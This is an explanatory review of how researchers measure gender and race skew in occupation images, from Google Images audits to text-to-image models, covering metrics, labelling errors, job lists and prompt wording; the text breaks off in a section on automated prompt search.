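# Bias measurement in image search engines as a precedent for auditing generative image models

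## Image search, image generation and what an audit counts

An image search for "engineer" returns a page of pictures, many of them showing people at work. A text-to-image model, a program that makes a new picture from a written description, also shows someone at work when given the same word. The word doesn't specify who that person should be, so the results can be used to measure how a system portrays an occupation. Researchers have done this with image search engines since 2015. They search for a list of job titles, label the people in the results as men or women (sometimes also by race), and compare the shares with labour statistics. Researchers now audit text-to-image models in much the same way, although the two kinds of system produce their pictures very differently.

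### Finding a picture and making one

Google tells website owners that its search engine works in three stages. In the first, crawling, automated programs download text, images and videos from web pages. No central register of web pages exists, so the crawlers find new pages through links on pages they have already crawled or through lists that site owners submit. They skip some of the pages they find, such as those behind a login. In the second stage, indexing, software analyses the downloaded material, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group and stores the information in a large database. In the third, serving, the engine finds pages that match a user's query and ranks them by estimated quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device.

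Image search is a form of retrieval, which means selecting and ranking pictures that already exist. The software works out what a photograph shows largely from the words around it. Google's advice on images lists captions, image titles, the text of the page and especially the alt text, a short description that site owners attach for people who cannot see the picture. Computer vision supplements the words, and the file name adds a very slight clue. A photograph of a woman at a drafting table can therefore appear under "engineer" because it was taken, published and placed near the right word. If the caption gives only her name and the day, the photograph is presumably less likely to appear, even if she is an engineer. A photograph of a hired model in a hard hat may rank well.

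A generator (a text-to-image model, or a product built on one) has no stock of pictures to look through. Many of the generators that researchers have audited are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to remove the noise again with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise alone. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, divide the machinery into three parts:

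- A text encoder turns the prompt, the user's written request, into a long list of numbers that captures associations between words and, in some encoders, between words and images.
- The main network transforms the noise into a picture over a series of steps, and the encoded prompt steers it throughout.
- A compression model lets the network work on a small, coded version of the picture, which saves computing power, and expands the result into pixels at the end.

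Many newer systems replace gradual denoising with flow matching, in which the network learns a more direct path from noise to picture, but Smith and colleagues find the same three parts in these systems.

The starting noise comes from a number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt, model and settings, the program produces the same picture. A new seed gives a different picture and possibly a different person. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) varied the seed to make 500 pictures for each job and each wording of the prompt. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) instead used the same 20 seeds for every job and for each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable models. They also held constant the number of steps and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences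 the picture.

Neither the prompt "engineer" nor the seed specifies a gender. The network has learned from its training pictures which faces, clothes and tools tend to accompany the word, and the noise generated from the seed steers the details that the prompt leaves open towards one of these possibilities. If nearly all of the learned possibilities are men, nearly every seed will produce a picture of a man.

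Searching for an image and generating one are similar enough for the user that *The Infinite Index* (Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues, 2022) proposed treating a text-to-image model as a kind of search index, with the prompt as the query. The paper also describes how the two differ. Generated pictures are new, apart from occasional reproductions of training images. A model produces a picture for every prompt, including prompts for which a search engine would find nothing. Only computing power limits how many pictures of an engineer a user can generate.

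### Auditing from outside

An algorithm audit is a study in which researchers send controlled inputs to a system from outside and measure its outputs. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace the method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field tests for racial discrimination in housing. Other researchers later sent employers made-up résumés with equal qualifications but different names. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a monograph also called *Auditing Algorithms*, describe the classic case, in which applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names.

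Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms, and search engines became a common subject. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithmic systems, 25 of which concerned search. Metaxa and colleagues stress that an auditor works without access to the system's internals and that findings emerge only in aggregate. Ninety-six men in a hundred pictures of engineers are much stronger evidence of bias than one picture of a male engineer. Stable Diffusion only partly fits the condition about access, since anyone can download it. Gupta and Brown ran all four versions on a consumer graphics card, but they too drew their conclusions from the pictures and not from the workings of the network.

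An occupation audit, unlike a résumé test, has no built-in comparison. In a résumé test, the researcher sends out two résumés that differ in one detail and compares the responses. An occupation auditor enters a neutral term such as "engineer" and counts, for example, how many of the people pictured are women. Sandvig and colleagues classify this as a scraping audit, which repeats queries without randomly assigning groups to different conditions, and they warn that such a design makes it hard to infer causes. The auditor also needs a benchmark to judge whether the percentage of women among pictured engineers is high or low.

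### From a percentage to a skew

That number comes from a reference distribution, the set of shares with which the auditor compares the pictures. Labour statistics are the usual choice, but an equal split, a page of search results or a model's training data can also serve. Representational skew is the gap between a group's share of the people pictured and its share in the reference distribution:

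skew = share in the pictures − share in the reference distribution

Gupta and Brown made 100 pictures of engineers with each of four Stable Diffusion models released between 2022 and 2024, and face-analysis software classified 96% to 97% of them as men. Women made up 16% of US engineers in 2023, according to labour statistics, so a model with 4 women in its 100 pictures has a skew of 4 − 16 = −12 percentage points for women. Against an equal split, the skew is 4 − 50 = −46 points. These results do not generalize to every later model. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the overall share of men across a set of professions ranges from 46.7% to 73.3%, depending on the model.

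The skew in a set of pictures depends on the distribution it is compared with, so a reported skew is incomplete without that reference distribution. Women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the official figures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). If 87 of 100 pictures of nurses show women, the set matches the workforce almost exactly but is 37 percentage points away from an equal split.

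Amplification, a common term in writing about image models, also needs a named comparison source, because it means a skew larger than that source's. Seshadri and colleagues found that 10% of the engineers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, looked like women, compared with 25% in the training pictures whose captions mention an engineer. Measured from an equal split, the model's skew was 40 points and that of the training pictures was 25, so by this comparison the model amplified the skew. But the prompt contained no word for gender, while many of the captions did. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only the training pictures whose captions also lacked such words, the share of women in those pictures fell to 10%, and the amplification for "engineer" disappeared even though the generated pictures were the same.

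All these figures concern perceived gender, the category that a human or a program assigns from appearance. Perceived race is assigned the same way. The label given to a photograph on the web may differ from how the person in it identifies, but a generated picture shows no real person, so an audit can classify only appearance.

Counting how often each group appears also misses presentational bias, which is a difference in how pictures show groups, through pose, expression, framing or apparent professionalism. For example, a page of ten engineers might show five men bending over machinery and five women smiling at the camera with their arms folded. The skew against an equal split is zero, but the two groups are portrayed very differently. An audit can measure presentational bias, but it needs further labels and usually more judgement from the people who assign them.

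### Where a bias can come from

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, the first occupation audit of image search, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) took their framework from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, two scholars of technology and values. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they distinguish three kinds of bias by origin.

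Pre-existing bias comes from individuals or society and exists before the system does. If the people who publish pictures of engineers mostly choose men, a search engine that indexes the web faithfully will return mostly men. Kay and colleagues point out that this can happen even if neither the algorithm nor its designer favours men. An image generator trained on web pictures can learn the same pattern.

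Technical bias comes from technical constraints. A search engine that relies on captions will tend to miss people whose pictures are poorly captioned, and if poor captions are more common for one group, that group will appear less often in the results. In image generators, Smith and colleagues point to the compression model as a source of this bias. It preserves the features that dominate the training data and may discard finer detail, such as particular skin tones, which the later stages cannot restore.

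Emergent bias arises in use, when a system does not fit the abilities or values of the people who use it. Deckers and colleagues consider generated pictures unsuitable for building knowledge, because nothing ties them to facts about the world. This may not matter to a designer who wants an illustration, but a pupil who uses the same tool to find out what sort of people become engineers is trying to build knowledge with it. Emergent bias arises from that use, even if nobody has changed the model.

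An occupation audit produces one number for all of this. If four pictures in a hundred show women, the cause could be a slanted web, a crude ranking method, a lossy compression step or any mixture of them, and the count alone cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot establish the "unfairly" in Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers on image models often conflate bias, a measurable disparity, with fairness, a standard that somebody has to choose and defend. Representational skew measures bias in this sense, and deciding whether a skew of −12 points is wrong, and how wrong, takes a separate argument.

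### Why engineers and nurses

Researchers settled on jobs partly because jobs matter socially. Kay and colleagues chose occupations for this reason, arguing that stereotypes about who does which work help to sort men and women into different careers and keep their pay unequal. Jobs can also be checked against official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in hundreds of occupations, and Kay and colleagues could treat its estimates as a "gold standard" for their comparison. Job titles are convenient too. The same word works as a search query and as the one changing word in a prompt template, a fixed wording such as "a photo of a [job]", so an auditor can run a whole occupation list (the set of job titles under test) through either kind of system. By 2025 jobs were so standard a subject that Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis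 of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, presented their work as an extension beyond them. Their 3,217 prompts also covered everyday activities, objects and settings, few of which have official statistics for comparison.

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) explicitly builds on audits of image search. It describes three views of any job: the workforce recorded in labour statistics, the people in search results, and the people in generated images. Naik and Nushi plot all three on one chart, a natural comparison that assumes the bars for search and generation measure the same sort of thing.

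Suppose an image search for "engineer" returns ten women among the first hundred people, and a generator given the same word also produces ten women in a hundred pictures. Against a workforce that is 16% female, both systems have a skew of −6 percentage points. The women in the search results are there because people photographed them, published the pictures and described them as engineers, and because a ranking method placed them near the top. The generator's women never existed, and another hundred seeds would produce different ones, perhaps seven or thirteen instead of ten. The same score may therefore mean different things for the two systems.

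## How the occupation audits of Google Images were done and what they found

Kay and colleagues ran their searches on Google Images between 26 and 29 July 2013. Only the first of the four studies in their paper compares pictures with labour statistics. In the other three, they examined how the pictures portray workers, which pictures people prefer and whether skewed results shift beliefs. Later auditors either copied the first study's procedure or changed it in ways that may have affected the result.

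### From 535 occupations to 45

Many of the 535 occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics make poor search terms, so Kay and colleagues narrowed the list to 96 terms. They removed categories that bundle several jobs together, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", and categories with no obvious search term, such as "Miscellaneous media and communication workers". They also removed jobs that people usually name with a gendered word, such as tailor and seamstress. A few official titles needed interpretation ("Police and sheriff's patrol officers" became "police officer"), and they kept these jobs only if all three authors agreed on the wording.

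For each search term, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 images and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. Three US-based workers recorded whether each image showed nobody, one person or several people, and whether those people were women, men, children or of unknown gender. The researchers used the majority label and discarded images without one.

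Kay and colleagues then dropped more than half of the jobs because of problems with the images. They dropped "firefighter" because the labellers reached a majority on only 64% of its images, short of the required 80%. Most of the images showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers called male anyway. "Dishwasher" returned mainly machines, and "baker" returned many people with the surname Baker. They dropped "hairdresser" because too many pictures showed a hairdresser with a client, and the labels didn't show which was which. They considered asking the labellers whether the person in question had the job, but decided against it because a labeller who expects hairdressers to be women may pick the woman, and the stereotype would then affect the measurement.

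To check that the remaining 45 jobs still resembled the original 535, Kay and colleagues used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the share of women the gap was 0.10, meaning that for any percentage of women, the fraction of jobs at or below it differs by at most about 10 percentage points between the two lists. The test gave no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.765), and neither did tests on the shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic workers.

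This check compares only who works in the jobs, so it can't show whether the pictures of the missing jobs had the same skew as the rest. That matters for "hairdresser", which dropped out because of its pictures. With only 45 jobs, the test could also miss a moderate difference.

### Two equations for two kinds of skew

Kay and colleagues wanted to separate two patterns that can occur together. One is stereotype exaggeration, in which a job that is 75% male is shown as more than 75% male in the pictures. The other is systematic under-representation, a shift against women across all jobs. They fitted two regression models that predict the log-odds of the share of women in the pictures. The log-odds of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

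Stereotyped model: log-odds of women in pictures = a + b × share of women in the job

Non-stereotyped model: log-odds of women in pictures = a + b × log-odds of women in the job

In the non-stereotyped model, if the share of women in a job's pictures matches their share of its workforce, the result is a straight line with intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. The stereotyped model produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if the curve passes through 50% on both axes and b is 6, women make up 18% of the people pictured for a job that is 25% women, and 82% for a job that is 75% women.

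The S-curve looked like a better fit for the 45 jobs, but the statistical evidence was weak. Vuong's test, which compares how closely two models fit the same data, gave z = 1.55 and a one-sided p = 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The comparison is also an indirect test of exaggeration, because the "non-stereotyped" equation can produce exaggeration too. With b = 1.5, it turns 25% women into 16%. Testing whether b exceeds 1 in that equation would have been more direct. Kay and colleagues claim only "some evidence" of exaggeration.

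Their evidence for systematic under-representation is firmer. They centred the stereotyped model on a job with 50% women, so that the intercept a gives the log-odds of women in the pictures for an evenly split job. If search results favoured neither gender overall, a would be zero. The estimate was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. Converting it into a share takes two steps:

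odds = e^(−0.26) = 0.77

share = 0.77 / (1 + 0.77) = 43.5%

The paper gives this share as "about 45%", and Naik and Nushi repeat that number. But the paper's interval, 38.9% to 48.2%, is centred on 43.5%, so the skew for an evenly split job is about −6.5 percentage points rather than −5.

Exaggeration and under-representation both lower the share of women in images of male-dominated jobs. In female-dominated jobs, exaggeration raises that share and under-representation lowers it, so it ends up close to women's actual share of the workforce.

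Individual jobs can fall far from the fitted curve. Women made up 11% of the people in results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to Langston (2015), who described the study for the University of Washington. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, making up 64% of those pictured and about half of those in the job, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

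### The same comparison with 2020 data

In *An Image of Society* (2021), Danaë Metaxa and several colleagues repeated the comparison with 2020 US workforce data and added race. They estimated that for a job in which 50% of workers were women, women would make up 42% of the people in the search results. They found little improvement in gender representation since the earlier audit.

On the log-odds scale, 42% is −0.32, well inside the interval that Kay and colleagues reported for 2013. The drop from 43.5% to 42% is therefore not evidence that Google's portrayal of an evenly split job got worse, but it also makes a large improvement unlikely.

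For a job with 22% people of colour, which is their share of the US workforce, the results showed 16%. This skew of −6 points is smaller than the −8 points for women, yet *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) summarises the same study as finding white people even more over-represented than men. Both descriptions can be right, because six points out of 22 is more than a quarter of the expected people of colour, whereas eight points out of 50 is about a sixth of the expected women. Measuring skew in percentage points tends to make the under-representation of a small group look mild.

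### Pew's audit by software

Pew Research Center (2018), a US polling and research organisation, replaced the human labellers with software and more than doubled the number of jobs. Its researchers started from the official list of occupations for 2017, dropped those with fewer than 100,000 workers and split compound titles into single jobs. They then used Google Trends to remove titles that people searched for less often than "childcare worker". They looked through the images for the remaining 239 searches and kept a job only if more than half of its images showed only people doing that job. They dropped "physical therapist", for example, because most of its images showed patients. The final set had 105 jobs and over 10,000 images, collected between July and September 2018.

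The software found every face in an image and classified each one as male or female, so a photograph of five colleagues counted five times. Kay and colleagues had kept only images in which everyone was the same gender.

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* found that women made up 40% of the people pictured and 46% of the workforce in the same jobs. Their share of the pictures was below their share of the workforce in 57% of the jobs, above it in 42%, and equal to it for pharmacists. The shortfall averaged 33 points in the ten jobs where it was largest and 12 points in the other 50 jobs where women were underrepresented. Women held 71% of bill collectors' jobs, for example, but made up only 20% of the bill collectors pictured.

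Women also appeared lower on the page, with the first woman at position 3.7 on average and the first man at 2.0. Most of this gap can be explained by the smaller number of women, without a separate bias in the ranking. If each picture shows one person and the order is random, the first woman should appear at roughly position 1 divided by women's share, so at about the fifth position when the share is 20%. Across all 105 jobs in Pew Research Center's data, this rule gives an average of about 3.3 for the first woman and 2.0 for the first man. Only the difference between 3.3 and 3.7 could point to a ranking effect, and even that is uncertain because many pictures show several people or none.

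The researchers also searched for a smaller set of translated job titles in 18 countries. Searches for "nurse" again returned mostly women, and searches for "professor" returned mostly men. The researchers could not calculate a skew because they did not have comparable labour statistics for every country.

One Pew Research Center result conflicts with the stereotype exaggeration that Kay and colleagues reported. If the pictures exaggerated stereotypes, more jobs should have been dominated by one gender in the pictures than in the workforce, but Pew found far fewer. Of the 105 jobs, 38% were at least 80% male or at least 80% female in the workforce, compared with only 21% in the pictures. The pictures also tended towards gender balance job by job, over-representing women in 40 of the 60 jobs held mostly by men and under-representing them in 40 of the 45 jobs held mostly by women.

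### Method, year or job list?

The labelling software is the first suspect, because random errors pull every share towards the middle. If a page shows only men and the software misreads one in ten of them, the page appears to be 10% female. Pew Research Center tested its software on 924 faces from the search results for which three human coders agreed, and it was right 88% of the time. Of the faces it called male, 93% were men, and it recognised 90% of the men. Together these figures imply that it misread about 10% of men as women and about 17% of women as men. The share of women it reports for a page should then be roughly:

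reported share = 0.10 + 0.73 × actual share

The software would report a page with 2% women as having 11%, and a page with 95% women as having 79%, just short of the 80% threshold. A page would need about 96% women to count as predominantly female, a higher share than in the workforce of any of the 105 jobs. If every page had matched the workforce exactly, the software would have reported only about 14 one-gender jobs, or 13%. Pew Research Center found 21%, so its low figure is not evidence against stereotype exaggeration.

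The same correction can be applied to the average shares:

| Jobs held mostly by | Number of jobs | Women in the workforce | Women in the pictures, as reported | Women in the pictures, roughly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 25% | 28% | 24% |
| Women | 45 | 74% | 57% | 65% |

The correction removes the apparent surplus of women in jobs held mostly by men. For example, women made up 15% of the image results for truck drivers but only 6% of actual truck drivers, and the correction lowers the 15% to about 7%. In jobs held mostly by women, the corrected share of women in the results is still about nine percentage points too low. Kay and colleagues had found the share in these jobs to be about right, so the findings still conflict, but less than they first appear to.

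These corrected figures are rough because they assume that the software made errors at the same rate on every page, yet its mistakes often involved blurry, small or partly hidden faces. Women made up 10% of the chief executives pictured, and the correction would leave almost none, which is hard to believe because that page probably consists largely of clear portraits.

Counting every face may explain part of the remaining shortfall. A picture of a paralegal may include a lawyer, and one of a restaurant host may include guests. In a job held mostly by women, these bystanders will usually add men to the count. A job could stay in the audit even if up to half of its images included bystanders. Kay and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving out mixed-gender pictures.

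In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) labelled Google's pictures using both human coders and software, which helps check the software explanation. Their main analysis used 6,392 human coders, with three coders labelling each face. Women appeared more under-represented when a deep learning classifier labelled the faces instead. This is consistent with the classifier misreading women more often than men, although it was a different program from Pew Research Center's.

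The year of the search may also have affected the results. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, searched for the 96 original job titles again in December 2019 and had people label the results. Women made up 45% of the pictures, up from 37% in the older collection. The share of pictures that went against a job's stereotype, such as a woman in a job held mostly by men, rose from 22% to 30%. Because the job list and the type of labeller were the same for both collections, these increases suggest that the results had become less stereotyped by the time of the Pew audit or soon after it.

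But the rise from 37% to 45% is hard to reconcile with the little improvement that Metaxa's team found a year later. The two comparisons measure different things, because Celis and Keswani report raw shares and Metaxa's team estimated the share for an evenly split job. Celis and Keswani also describe the older collection as 400 images per job, with a tenth of them labelled, while Kay and colleagues describe it as 100 images per job, all labelled. If these are different sets of images, part of the rise could come from the change of sample.

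According to the University of Washington, Google has since claimed to have fixed the problem. But the university's researchers got fewer women when they searched for "CEO United States" instead of "CEO". If Google did change its results, an audit's findings would depend a good deal on the year it was done.

Kay and colleagues excluded compound job titles, but Pew Research Center split them and gave each half the workforce statistics of the whole, which clearly affects the numbers. Singers and musicians therefore share one reference figure, 38% women. The pictures showed 62% women for "singer" and 29% for "musician", so they appear to over-represent women among singers and under-represent them among musicians, but the two jobs may simply have different workforces. "Restaurant host" and "restaurant hostess" share a figure of 86%, even though "hostess" already specifies a woman. Such mismatches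 add noise to the reference distribution, which tends to flatten the relationship between workforce and pictures and make exaggeration harder to see.

Labelling probably explains more of the conflict than the year or the job list does, because its effect is large, runs in the right direction and follows from error rates that the researchers measured themselves. The remaining evidence for stereotype exaggeration is weak, resting on 45 jobs and a p-value of 0.06. There is much better evidence for a general shift against women. Correcting for labelling errors only raises the overall share of women in the Pew pictures from 40% to about 41%, still some five points below their share of the workforce.

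### Audits published since 2024

Guilbeault and colleagues ran by far the largest of these audits. They took 3,495 names for kinds of people, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected the top 100 Google images for each. They searched from new accounts on servers in New York, and repeat searches from five other cities, including Bangalore and Frankfurt, gave the same results. They could match 685 of the names to occupations in the 2019 labour statistics.

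Guilbeault and colleagues measured gender on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The matched occupations averaged 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images, which means women made up 46% of the workforce and 42.5% of the people pictured, a skew of −3.5 points. Women were again underrepresented, though by less than in the earlier audits, this time with human labels and a list of occupations many times longer. This average can't settle whether the images exaggerate stereotypes, because showing too many men in men's jobs and too many women in women's jobs would cancel out. Guilbeault and colleagues do report that gender associations are more extreme in images for both male-typed and female-typed categories, but they are comparing images with the text of news articles, not with the workforce.

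The paper appeared in 2024, but its searches date from August 2020, so its results cover much the same period as the audit by Metaxa's team and are weak evidence of what Google returns now.

Studies of single occupations show how far one job can differ from the average. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that 64% of the ophthalmologists in search results were men, compared with 73% of those practising in the United States and 71% in Canada. Women were therefore overrepresented by nine percentage points relative to the US figure and seven relative to the Canadian one. The authors suggest that hospitals and professional bodies may be promoting diversity in the pictures they publish, or that some doctors are more visible online.

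For politicians, *Finding the white male* (2024) used the names of national parliaments as queries and calculated the share of women in each image. Women appeared less often than men on all three of the study's measures, for both lower and upper chambers. This is a skew relative to an equal split, but many parliaments have more men than women, so the study also compared the images with women's actual share of seats.

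*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* covers nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google and four other sites. It reports that women look younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The apparent age gap was widest for jobs with high status and pay.

The researchers chose the queries in all of these audits. Gleason and colleagues instead collected 54,070 different image searches that 643 US residents had made on Google and Bing in 2020, and ran them again in August 2022. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, which return pictures of people without naming a particular person or group. Over 30% of those concerned fashion, by far the largest category.

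## What an occupation list and its wording measure

The result of an occupation audit depends partly on which occupations the auditor lists and how they word each request. Two auditors testing the same system on the same day can get different figures if one lists more building trades, or if one asks for "a portrait of a doctor" and the other for "a doctor at work".

### Where the lists come from

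Naik and Nushi took most of the occupations in their prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, including "crane operator", "optician" and "telemarketer", from the list that Metaxa's team had used on Google Images. Reusing the list let them compare generated pictures with search results for each job, but it also meant they tested the generators on jobs that other researchers had chosen for a search engine.

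Seshadri and colleagues modelled their list of occupations on research into gender bias in language software. The list is weighted towards the professions, the arts and politics. It includes poet, senator and prime minister, but not plumber, electrician or carpenter. It also has separate entries for "doctor" and "physician", and for "attorney" and "lawyer".

Two later audits went back to official US lists. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) uses 92 hand-picked job titles, including "seamstress" and "tailor", the kind of gendered titles that Kay and colleagues had removed. Girrbach and colleagues used all 575 occupations in the labour statistics. Where a category combines several jobs, they had a language model shorten it, so that "Carpet, floor, and tile installers and finishers" became "carpet installer". The shorter title keeps the job in the audit, but the official share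 of women still refers to the whole category.

| Audit | System | Jobs | Origin of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Google Images | 45 | Labour statistics, cut down from 535 |
| Pew Research Center | Google Images | 105 | Labour statistics, with compound titles split |
| Naik and Nushi | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1 | 44 | Mostly the search audit by Metaxa's team |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 62 | Modelled on research into language software |
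| Kolli and colleagues | Four newer generators | 92 | Official classification, selected by hand |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Five newer generators | 575 | Labour statistics, with titles shortened |

### The jobs that drop out

When Naik and Nushi tested image generators, "garbage collector" and "truck driver" tended to produce containers and trucks, just as "dishwasher" had returned machines in the search audit. In images of photographers, cameras hid the photographers' faces, and "tax collector" repeatedly produced caricatures.

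Each of these exclusions is reasonable, but together they can skew the list's gender balance. If jobs that involve large equipment are mostly men's jobs, as truck driving is, dropping them raises the average share of women in the pictures even though the system hasn't changed.

Later audits of generators lost far fewer jobs. Girrbach and colleagues dropped a job for a given model if fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures were usable, yet they kept between 570 and 574 of the 575 jobs for each model. Their prompts had the form "a person working as a carpenter". Mentioning a person probably helped, but the models were also newer.

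Naik and Nushi chose the wording separately for each model to get more usable faces. They tested several templates and settled on "a portrait of a" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of a" for Stable Diffusion. This made the pictures easier to label, but any difference between the two models could then come from the prompts.

### What an average over the list hides

In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, with two sets of generic job prompts. It produced 53% men with prompts curated by people and 69% with prompts written by a language model.

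Plitsis and colleagues attribute the seemingly balanced 53% to opposite skews that cancel out. A list made up half of nurses and half of mechanics would average 50% women if the generator showed every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man. Most audits also weight every title equally, so a sawing machine operator affects the average as much as a registered nurse, although far more people work as nurses.

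Reporting the skew for each job separately avoids this problem. The estimate by Kay and colleagues for an evenly split job also largely avoids it, because their regression accounts for each job's actual share of women. Pew Research Center's overall share of women is more exposed to it, although comparing that figure with women's share of the workforce in the same jobs removes part of the effect.

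### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

A search engine could improve its results for one notorious query without changing how it ranks pictures of people in general. Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah of the University of Washington therefore added a country to the job title in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), and found that "CEO United States" returned fewer women than "CEO".

Google may have patched only the query "CEO", which is the obvious explanation for the drop, but adding words to a query also changes which pictures match. "CEO United States" may bring up more news photographs of the people who actually run American companies, while "CEO" alone brings up stock photographs of models. The share of women could then fall even if Google had never treated "CEO" specially. One way to separate the two explanations would be to add "United States" to jobs that had never attracted bad publicity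 and see whether the drop was smaller. Under either explanation, a good result for "CEO" is weak evidence about similar queries.

### Four ways to ask for a doctor

Generators are sensitive to wording as well, and here the evidence is much more detailed. Seshadri and colleagues put each of their 62 jobs into four templates, none of which mentions gender:

- "A photo of the face of a [job]"
- "A portrait photo of a [job]"
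- "A photo of a [job] smiling"
- "A photo of a [job] at work"

The table gives the share of women that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced. The last row is a simple average over their full list.

| Job | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 38% | 9% | 13% | 53% |
| Physician | 46% | 3% | 37% | 62% |
| Surgeon | 82% | 20% | 51% | 82% |
| Attorney | 51% | 12% | 44% | 68% |
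| Engineer | 11% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 62 jobs | 48% | 31% | 40% | 48% |

Each figure is based on up to 500 pictures, so chance can explain a difference of a few points but not one of forty. The wording can even reverse a skew. Among pictured attorneys, women's share was 38 points below an equal split in portraits and 18 points above it at work. A synonym can matter nearly as much as a template. For example, a smiling physician was almost three times as likely to be a woman as a smiling doctor.

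The four figures for "doctor" average 28%, but no template gave a share within nine points of that. The average describes an arbitrary mixture of wordings, and a fifth template would change it. Seshadri and colleagues sensibly recommend using several prompts, but auditors who do so should also publish the result for each one.

The table also casts doubt on part of Naik and Nushi's comparison of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When they asked only for a person, 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. But they asked DALL-E 2 for a "portrait" and Stable Diffusion for a "photo", and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the portrait wording lowered the share of women for most jobs. If it had a similar effect in DALL-E 2, the wording caused some of the apparent difference between the models.

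### Does wording still matter in newer models?

Girrbach and colleagues tested two versions of Flux and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, all released in 2024. They replaced "a person" in their prompts with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". "An individual" produced somewhat more men and "a person" somewhat more women, but no wording shifted the overall balance much.

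This is reassuring about small changes to the opening words, but it is weaker evidence about terms like "portrait" or "at work", which change the kind of picture requested. Because the comparison averages over thousands of prompts, large shifts for individual jobs could cancel out.

Kolli and colleagues made bigger changes to the prompts. They asked FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image for pictures of a worker with no setting, in a setting that suits the job, or in an unrelated one such as a supermarket or a park. For each job, each model made ten pictures for each of 18 wordings, 180 in total, and a vision-language model labelled up to 30 features of every picture.

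Some gender associations barely changed. Across all settings, dancers were women in 98% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the model, and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%. But Kolli and colleagues chose these jobs to illustrate persistence, and both jobs resemble nursing in the table above, where all the nurses were women under every template. The examples don't show what happens to jobs with less lopsided gender splits, such as attorney, where wording mattered most in the older model.

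In a broader test of rewording, they found that 93.3% of the pairings of a job with a label, such as a welder with gloves, showed no significant change between wordings. This result is less general than it sounds, because the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the pictures made without a setting. At that rate, a label would appear about twice in 180 pictures, so rarely that a statistical test could hardly detect a change. For the much more common labels describing camera framing and angle, the share with no significant change was only 64.9%.

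Kolli and colleagues also ran into the problem of averaging over a list. They scored how concentrated the labels for a feature are:

concentration = 1 − H / log K

Here K is the number of possible labels, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over them. The score for gender is 0 if half the people are women and half are men, and 1 if all are women. Averaged over all features, the score for the pooled jobs rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings, while the average score for individual jobs fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings therefore made pictures of different jobs more alike, but made pictures of the same job slightly more varied on average.

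### Searching for the wording that skews most

Plitsis and colleagues automated the search for prompts that produce a skew. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step the program tries several continuations, and small classifiers read the image generator's internal activity to estimate how likely the resulting person is to look like, say, a man. The program then keeps the continuations with the highest scores:

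score = log(probability of the prompt) + λ × log(average probability of a man)

The first term favours natural language and the second favours pictures of men. A larger λ gives more weight to the pictures.

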